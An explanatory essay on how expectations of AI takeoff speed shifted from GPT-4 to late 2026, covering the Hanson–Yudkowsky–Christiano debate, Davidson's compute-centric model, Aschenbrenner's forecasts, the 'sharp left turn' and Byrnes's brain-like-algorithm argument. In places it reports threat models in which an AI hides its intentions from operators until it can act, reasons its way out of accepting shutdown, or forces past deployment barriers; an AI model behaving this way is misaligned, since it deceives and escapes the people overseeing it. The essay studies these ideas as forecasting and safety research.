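# How Expectations of AI Takeoff Changed, from GPT-4 to Late 2026

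## What takeoff means and what was expected before GPT-4

AI takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design a better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit what Good only implied, that the process can repeat, with one system building a second, which builds a third. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement. They usually reserve "intelligence explosion" for a cycle that produces years of progress in months or less, since the cycle could also just speed up progress by some multiple, or stop.

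People have long disagreed about the length of a takeoff, with estimates ranging from minutes to centuries. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model that could write, program and pass professional exams. From then on, forecasters could check their views against capable general-purpose systems, and many changed their minds, some more than once.

### Speed and dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly things change after that. Two forecasters can have the same timeline but very different views of takeoff speed. Suppose both expect human-level AI in 2032. One thinks that by the end of 2033 AI systems will have made several decades' worth of scientific progress. The other thinks 2033 will look much like 2032, with cheaper systems and better products, and that AI far beyond human ability will still be decades away.

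Writers define labels such as "slow" and "fast" takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a takeoff as slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a test that uses only economic statistics. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

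That is still very fast. Doubling world output in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent recently. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated past doubling times in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). The doubling that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the one that ended in 1913 took 33, and the shortest, which ended in 1977, took 15. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, which Bostrom would have called moderate, would therefore double output nearly four times as fast as the record, and a doubling within one year would follow.

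Davidson restates the test as a ratio, dividing each doubling time by the next. A ratio of four or more means a fast takeoff, and two or less means a slow one. From 1100 to 1913 the ratios were between two and three. Christiano's best guess was that they would stay near two as AI advanced. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four, followed by ratios slightly below two.

A comment, apparently by Christiano, under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the arithmetic for how fast AI output would have to grow to fail the test. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes total output from two to four times human output. Four years before that rise began,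 AI output was about one eightieth of human output, so total output had roughly doubled over those four years, before counting ordinary human growth. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the dividing line. If human and AI work complement each other, so that each makes the other more valuable, takeoff is slower than this.

Economic output also lags behind AI capabilities. Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, because regulation, caution or a shortage of physical equipment can keep a capable system out of the economy for years. A gradual rise in capabilities could also lead to a sudden impact if a misaligned system forced its way past those barriers.

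### The positions before 2023

The best-known early argument took place on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts it. Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people improve many technologies and each invention helps make others possible, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for railways. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he supported this view by arguing that most innovation consists of small improvements and that academic progress, measured by how often papers are cited, does not arrive in large lumps. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to appear without much warning. He also thought it was probably at least a century away.

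Hanson expected growth to be broad but also very fast. In a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes, he extrapolated from the last two great changes in the growth rate and guessed that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, would come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. Even if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, he expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. Most economists would find such a transition wild, but Hanson's timeline for it was one of the longest in the debate.

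Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff, a jump from modest to overwhelming ability with little warning in the economy or in earlier systems. He restated this view in a line-by-line reply to Christiano's essay, published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In that scenario, world output would meet Christiano's test for a fast takeoff only in the trivial sense that an AI consuming the solar system would double output quickly.

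Christiano argued for continuity in two steps. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system will have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power, so the world will already be changing very quickly when the stronger one arrives. Yudkowsky accepted the first step but disputed the second, arguing that technology can improve smoothly while its consequences do not. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its intentions from its operators has every reason to lie low, while one that can hide all of them can act. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators cause the delay.

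Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most sharply over what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. The two species have very similar brains, yet humans have vastly more effect on the world. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can produce competence across many domains at once. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for little else, so their weaker systems should be useful too. Yudkowsky thought his point held whatever the selection was for, and he saw no reason why AI developers could not stumble on such a change.

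Yudkowsky's examples show that a precursor can have most of a technology's ingredients and almost none of its impact. They are weaker as a forecast, and he presented his concrete story of a self-improving AI as one possibility that Christiano's premise left open. Most past technologies supported Christiano's view, with nuclear weapons as the largest exception, but none of them could do research on itself. The dispute was also hard to settle in advance because, if output stays on trend until the last moment, as Yudkowsky believed, years of calm economic statistics are not evidence for either view.

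Neither man was certain of his position. According to the comment on AI output, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent probability when he wrote the 2018 essay and 40 to 50 percent later. Almost all of the later probability was for scenarios close to his dividing line between slow and fast takeoff, and he gave a sudden jump less than 10 percent.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Shortly before GPT-4's release, Davidson tried to turn the argument into a calculation. He circulated a draft in January 2023 and published the final version that June as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023). He estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their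 work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The end point is roughly human-level AI, so the period he measures leads up to takeoff in the sense used above. Davidson's best guess was that going from there to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, would take less than a year.

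The model treats all progress as growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute, just as buying twice as many chips would. For the largest training run in the world, effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent.

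AI can feed back into that product through three loops, each of which produces better AI that can do more of the work in the next round.

- Software: AI systems help to find better algorithms, which make existing chips go further. This loop needs no new factories and can turn fastest, although a shortage of chips for experiments may hold it back. Whether it can sustain its own acceleration depends on the returns to software research.
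- Chip design: AI helps engineers design chips that do more computation per dollar. The gains have to wait until manufacturers upgrade their plants or build new ones.
- Chip production: AI adds to the world's output, and some of the extra money and labour goes into making more chips. Davidson's model represents this through spending, with a richer economy buying more computation. It is the slowest loop because it runs through construction.

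Davidson estimated takeoff time by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to go from the 20 percent system to the 100 percent system. He put it at four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but considered anything from one to eight orders plausible because he had little evidence. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 300 times the computation of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested two.

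To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson first assumed that nobody used AI to help. Rising investment alone would then add about half an order of magnitude a year and cross the gap in eight years. A fuller version of the model, with more bottlenecks, gave 12 years, and adding automation shortened this to about five. If AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks in a kind of work, people can concentrate on the rest, and output is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − x). AI systems can also run in far greater numbers than the people they replaced, which raises the multiplier to as much as 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Automating half of research tasks would therefore make research two to eight times as fast.

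He then ran the model many times with varied inputs, and the median fell to about three years. Part of the fall came from ruling out impossible combinations of inputs, since a system that needs little compute cannot also be a long way off. The rest came from allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy. Finally, he used his judgement to adjust the results for what the model leaves out.

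| Years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, model | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Whole economy, Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| AI and chip research only, model | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| AI and chip research only, Davidson's own estimate | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The research rows show longer periods because those periods begin at an earlier point. By the time AI can handle a fifth of the general economy, it may already be doing much of AI research.

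The model assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute, which puts it on Christiano's side of the argument. But in his January 2023 post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson still gave about a 15 percent chance to a takeoff of under a year with no discontinuity. People in the earlier debate had often treated "continuous" and "slow" as synonyms, and his estimate was a good reason to stop. He also expected deployment to lag, with AI taking perhaps ten years to spread from a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them if people kept it under control.

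The post also shows how timelines and takeoff speed affect each other. Davidson gave a 25 percent chance to a takeoff of under a year, based on his median guess that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. With a median of 10³¹, the chance rose to 40 percent. If human-level AI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and developers have a smaller gap to cross before reaching it. They can cross much of that gap just by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. So news that shortens someone's timeline can reasonably shorten the takeoff they expect.

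The model's largest weakness is its distance estimate, which rests on guesses about GPT-3 and on brain sizes. The model also leaves out training data, deployment delays and any wholly new approach to building AI. Someone who believes in a sudden takeoff would expect the model to go wrong because of the last omission.

### Events from 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers.
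- March 2025: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish.
- April 2025: The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the scenario *AI 2027*, and goes on revising the forecasts behind it.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, in a year when a number of forecasters turn toward slower expectations.
- 2025 and 2026: Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, spread through the AI companies' own research.
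- November 2026: Forecasters revise their expectations again, with METR's assessment of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the evidence.

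## GPT-4 and the forecasts of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, along with its scores on a long list of exams written for people. It placed around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-3.5, released less than a year before, had placed around the 10th. On the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate admissions test, the percentile rose from the 25th to the 80th. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for any of these exams. Outside researchers found similar jumps. On an exam for trainee plastic surgeons, GPT-3.5 placed in the 3rd percentile and GPT-4 in the 97th compared with 1,255 residents, according to *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023).

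A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, collected some of the reactions in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on one by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Aschenbrenner also reprints examples from "Sparks of AGI", a paper by Microsoft researchers, in which GPT-4 solves advanced high-school mathematics problems and writes long programs that draw complicated plots. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 experts already thought AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by 2023.

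GPT-4 was much weaker at problems that take many steps. It solved 3 of 45 hard Leetcode programming puzzles and ranked below the 5th percentile in programming contests. On one high-school mathematics competition it scored lower than GPT-3.5. It still made up facts, and it could not learn from experience. The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas). He meant that it did at least as well as a well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task.

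GPT-4's best-known score, on the bar exam, also looked weaker after Eric Martínez re-analysed it. According to the summary of his findings in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), GPT-4 ranked in the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July, but only in the 45th among those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it ranked in the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. *Caveat Lector* (2024) adds that one pass, by a model whose training data OpenAI kept secret, is weak evidence about real legal work. The gain over GPT-3.5 was still large, but GPT-4 was further from doing a lawyer's job than the headline figure suggested.

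### Earlier dates

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from the public, came to expect AGI much sooner. Ten days after GPT-4's release, the site's forecast was that a "weak" AGI would be publicly announced in a little over two years and a more demanding version in about ten (Leong 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). The Decoder reported a forecast of January 2026 for weak AGI, about 25 years earlier than the community had predicted in early 2020.

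The demanding question asks when a system will pass a very hard Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and do well on academic and programming benchmarks. According to Longterm Wiki, the median forecast after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 was about the middle of 2030, some three years earlier than the median in March 2023. Half of the individual forecasts fell between the end of 2026 and early 2039, so forecasters still disagreed about the decade.

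GPT-4 caused only part of this shortening of timelines. Matuschak dates it to 2022 and 2023 together, and Metaculus forecasters had several impressive models to react to in 2022. Other groups had also started from much later dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put forecasts from a 2022 tournament into an existing model of how much computation advanced AI would need. The resulting dates for advanced AI were 2060 using the forecasts of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, and 2046 using those of the experts.

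Geoffrey Hinton's revision drew the most attention, because his research on neural networks underlies all these systems. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. Fox News' *Lawmakers consider regulations on artificial intelligence* quotes the interview. In early May he left Google and told the New York Times that he had once thought the technology was 30 to 50 years away or more. On Twitter he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His earlier estimate differs between the two accounts, but in both the upper end fell from about 50 years to 20.

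Hinton had long believed that neural networks were inferior to the way brains work, but the progress of the previous five years changed his mind, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In a later interview that Fortune reported, he said that AGI could arrive in ten years or less and that AI had developed even faster than he expected.

The Metaculus questions and Hinton's ranges are timelines, not forecasts of takeoff speed. Hinton also worried about what would follow, and *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him asking how people would survive it.

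### One model, two readings

People who expected a gradual takeoff could point to OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. OpenAI trained small models with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the computation and c is the loss that more computation can't remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was very accurate. The company also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of programming problems.

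Percentiles can make steady progress look like a leap, because most human test takers have similar scores. On the plastic surgery exam, GPT-3.5 answered 51 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78 percent, a solid improvement that was enough to overtake nearly all the human test takers. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 was about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with 10 to 30 times more effective compute. An improvement of one standard deviation would move a test taker from the 31st percentile to the 69th.

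A smooth loss curve is weaker evidence about abilities. OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. People who expected a sudden takeoff could also accept the curve, since they expected the jump to come later.

On the other reading, a system that could already match a bright teenager on short tasks might be only a few improvements away from human level, and AI companies could make those improvements quickly by buying more chips. As in Davidson's model, a smaller gap would mean an earlier date for human-level AI and a shorter takeoff. Companies can also run many copies of a finished model at once, so the first human-level system would provide a very large workforce.

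These readings are compatible, because ability can rise smoothly with effective compute and still rise very fast in calendar time if effective compute grows tenfold every year. Aschenbrenner based his forecast on that combination.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. He counted the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which effective compute had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then asked how many more would follow. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another equally large increase in effective compute should produce an equally large jump in ability.

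He took his figures for computation from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-2 used about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. His totals, in orders of magnitude, are these:

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
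| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The past column is accurate apart from a small correction. Dividing GPT-4's lower figure by GPT-2's gives a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, so the range for the total starts at 4.3. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 comes out at a factor of 75, but Davidson used 300. The combined increase over two such steps changes by more than an order of magnitude depending on which figure is right.

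Aschenbrenner's forecast of five orders of magnitude is a little higher than his yearly rates imply. He assumed that computation and algorithms would each add half an order of magnitude a year, which makes four over four years. He reached five partly because the period from March 2023 to the end of 2027 is closer to five years. His best guess for algorithms was two, which leaves three for computation. That is the top of his range, and it would require a cluster of chips costing over $100 billion. He also conceded that GPT-3 had been a one-off, because OpenAI had gone from a small experiment to a whole data centre in a single step.

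He separately counted "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it write out its reasoning, giving it tools, and wrapping it in software that plans and checks its work. On a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, the base GPT-4 model succeeded 5 percent of the time. The released version reached 20 percent, and better training, tools and surrounding software brought the same model to nearly 40 percent. He expected the largest remaining gain to come from letting models think for the equivalent of months instead of minutes.

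From this Aschenbrenner concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. His count of effective compute is reasonably careful, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an analogy, and the table doesn't show how many orders of magnitude separate GPT-4 from a good researcher. Critics objected to the comparison at the time, and Aschenbrenner himself called it "difficult and flawed". He also thought there was a real chance that progress would stall for lack of training text. Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and he estimated that a large public crawl of the web held only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed.

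Aschenbrenner had once thought it unreasonable to put so much probability on AGI arriving in a single decade. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty was about how much effective compute AGI needs, and that effective compute was growing unusually fast. Once spending approaches a trillion dollars per cluster, he argued, it can grow little faster than the economy, and the gains from specialised chips will mostly be used up. He concluded that AGI should come either within about ten years or possibly much later.

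### A decade of progress in a year

The second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, is about takeoff speed. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude a decade. Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could make a decade's worth of that progress in a year or less.

Aschenbrenner first estimated how many automated researchers AI companies could run. He assumed the companies would have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour. A dollar bought 33,000 tokens at GPT-4 Turbo's price, so 30 million chips could produce a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the thinking of about 170 million people. He rounded this up to 200 million and set aside half of the chips for experiments, which left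 100 million researchers working day and night.

With 10 million chips instead of 30 million, the same calculation still gives about 28 million researchers. The result depends more on two other assumptions: that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of a good researcher's thought, and that a far more capable model would cost no more per token to run than GPT-4 Turbo did.

A leading lab had a few hundred researchers in 2024, so Aschenbrenner was describing up to a million times more research labour, but he claimed only that research would go ten times faster. If the speed of research rises as a fixed power of labour, a power of one sixth is enough to produce that speedup. His claim therefore allows for steeply diminishing returns, but not for a hard ceiling, where researchers have run every useful experiment their chips allow and extra thinking adds nothing.

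Aschenbrenner therefore considered a shortage of chips for experiments the most important objection. The best version of it came from his friend James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress on leading models. Bradbury attributed this to the academics' lack of computation. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had worked on other problems and did not know the labs' methods, and that Google DeepMind had not pulled ahead of OpenAI despite reportedly having much more computation for experiments. He also thought automated researchers could get ten times more out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments better and testing ideas at small scale. His colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only valuable experiments would reduce the computation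 needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Their estimate supports part of his claim, but it is an opinion about a situation nobody had experienced.

Another objection was that ideas get harder to find, so progress would soon stall. Aschenbrenner answered with a rough estimate of the returns to software research. Algorithmic efficiency had improved about 100 times in four years, while a leading lab's research effort had grown at most 10 times. That is 6.6 doublings of efficiency for 3.3 doublings of effort, or returns of about 2, well above the 1 needed for progress to speed itself up. But by his own trend, the labs' computation had also grown about 100 times over those years, and some of the improvement surely came from that. The returns to labour alone are therefore lower, and later estimates of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on how much lower.

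Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which would make the takeoff more gradual. In that case, automated engineers with blind spots would speed up work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems that do more than 90 percent of the research would make progress at least three times faster, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive in 2028 or 2029. He ruled out an overnight explosion and expected the transition from automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, possibly a few months or a few years. Davidson had already guessed that a similar transition would take less than a year, so Aschenbrenner's forecast was new mainly in its early date.

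### The dated claims in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and construction have done much better than his forecasts about politics. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked his predictions in May 2026 and counted eight clear successes and eight failures. The successes included the predictions that extra computation when a model is run would be the next big source of progress and that electricity would limit construction in the United States more than chips would. The failures included the predictions that the labs would merge voluntarily and that export controls would tighten. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a post written partly with AI, graded three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind.

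Spending has exceeded the forecast in Aschenbrenner's essay, which put worldwide AI investment at about $500 billion for 2026. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta alone expected to spend between $800 billion and $900 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter by Ed Zitron, who thinks most of the money is wasted. Aschenbrenner also predicted a one-gigawatt cluster in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the campus Oracle and OpenAI are using in Abilene, Texas, is due to reach 1.2 gigawatts that year.

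AI revenue lagged behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that a large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. That May, beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026) quoted Zitron's figures of $37 billion a year for Microsoft and $15 billion for Amazon, with most of each coming from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Training computation also departed from its earlier trend. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, and still got a better model for coding and search. More of the improvement came from training after the initial run, which Aschenbrenner would have called unhobbling. This is consistent with his broader argument, but his simplest chart, of raw computation, became a worse guide to what models could do.

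The forecast that matters most for takeoff, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, still has a year to come true. Coding agents spread through the AI companies in 2025 and 2026, about when he expected flawed automated engineers. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described labs and investors organising themselves around AI that improves itself. Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on such AI at OpenAI, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop it.

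## How believers in a sudden takeoff explained gradual progress

Language models visibly improved after 2020, and people had time to get used to each one before the next arrived. This seemed to count against Yudkowsky, who had expected a sudden takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, he had already argued that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once you know what to graph, and still surprise the people living through it. That argument explains why smooth curves need not be reassuring, but it doesn't specify what would change suddenly. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gave more definite answers.

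### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expected the jump to come in how widely an AI can apply its abilities. He guessed that some team would eventually build a system that works far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need practice at its most dangerous skills, just as humans reached the moon without having evolved to build rockets. He called this a "sharp left turn".

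Soares expected the system's good behaviour to fail at the same moment. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, which gave them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to reason about descendants, they kept those desires and invented condoms rather than making descendants their goal. Soares thinks AI training will go the same way. Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, so improvement pulls it toward general competence, but nothing pulls its goals toward the ones its developers wanted. A weak system may learn to accept being switched off, but a stronger one can work out that this would stop it from achieving anything.

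The year before GPT-4 came out, Soares predicted that early systems would improve on tests of alignment, including moral questions, and warned that this would create a false sense of security. He still thought a single team could reach overwhelming ability first. But his argument did not rely on recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

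The usual objection, from Christiano, is that a state or large company would already have a slightly weaker AI and could use it to hold the new one back. Soares answered that evolution is our only example of intelligence developing, and that its trends changed sharply with humans. For example, our machines fly faster and higher than any animal and carry more cargo. He acknowledged the standard replies, such as that evolution optimises clumsily, or that human power came from culture, which AI cannot gain a second time, but he chose not to argue with them. His case therefore depends on the same comparison with chimpanzees that Yudkowsky and Christiano had failed to settle.

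Other researchers claim the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes reviewed both positions in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. His conclusion was mostly pessimistic.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, after the public had watched two and a half years of progress beyond GPT-4. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by a former colleague of theirs, compares the book with the older argument, which had two premises. The first was that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die. The second was that the world would still look like today's when superintelligence arrived, because weaker AI would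 have had little effect on it or because superintelligence would come very soon.

The reviewer also made that argument until about 2020, then began to change position on takeoff speed. On the reviewer's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer make the argument. They take no position on timelines and do not want to claim that weaker AI will be unimportant. This is a large concession, because gradual progress threatened the second premise. They still conclude that building superintelligence would kill everyone, but now because current techniques are inadequate. Their argument no longer depends on a sudden takeoff, though one would make things worse.

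The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs a reason why lessons from weaker systems will not carry over to the first one that could kill everyone. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book less coherent than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's earlier writing, with premises they never fully explain. Commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she said she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objected to the claim that current techniques are certain to fail. She added that she did not think gradual progress guaranteed safety. The philosopher William MacAskill took a similar line in the exchange around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denying that he believed all will be well as long as capability trends hold. Both sides could therefore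 accept gradual progress and still disagree about how much people will learn from it.

### Byrnes and the brain-like algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a view much closer to the original idea of a sudden takeoff, or "foom". He accepts that language models are impressive and that companies are steadily improving them. But he thinks they are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, so their steady progress is weak evidence about how suddenly a different kind of algorithm would take off.

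Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its folded outer layer, as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution has changed it little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with that same design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars in funding. Byrnes concludes that at least one far more powerful learning algorithm exists and that someone will eventually find it.

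He thinks a researcher could then train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. He contrasts this with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

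A brain-like system could stay obscure until very late in its development because it would not learn by imitating human writing. Language models get most of their power from that imitation, which takes them quickly to human-like performance on many tasks and, in Byrnes's view, not far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For most of its development it would look worse than an ordinary chatbot, so few people would use it or pay attention to it. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do intellectual work that chatbots could not, it would need only a little more research and training to surpass all humans.

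Byrnes's argument also doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Bostrom had described the speed of a takeoff as the effort applied to improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect language models to take off quickly assume that the difficulty is high and rising, but that automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes assumes that the difficulty will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. He argues that an AI good enough to redesign itself would already be past the important step.

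One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs look simple once someone has found them, and that the core of intelligence may be like that. He expects language models to help the search for the new algorithm only in the way that Google or a programming library does.

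A commenter under the essay raised the harder problem that a weak version of the algorithm would come first. Researchers would combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee fast progress either, since the field took many years to build today's language models even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

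The commenter also cited AlphaZero to argue against Byrnes. In Go, ten times more computation raised skill by perhaps two to four standard deviations, measured against human players. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the champion is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which would take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI that is matching top human experts, the commenter expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

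In defence of a sudden takeoff, Byrnes argues that a gradual one would need a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he cannot think of one. A commenter suggested the efficiency of the algorithm, which might start out a thousand times worse than the brain's. Language models did have that bottleneck, but nobody has seen the algorithm a brain-like system would use, so the disagreement is about how well the history of language models predicts the development of such a system.

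Even if the jump requires a new algorithm, it may not be far away. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years, and pointed out that GPT-4 came only five years after the first language models of its kind. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes the same argument against people who dismiss AI risk because they expect language models to fall short. The important question is how much has to be new, and the landmarks have come closer together: modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning before answering in 2024.

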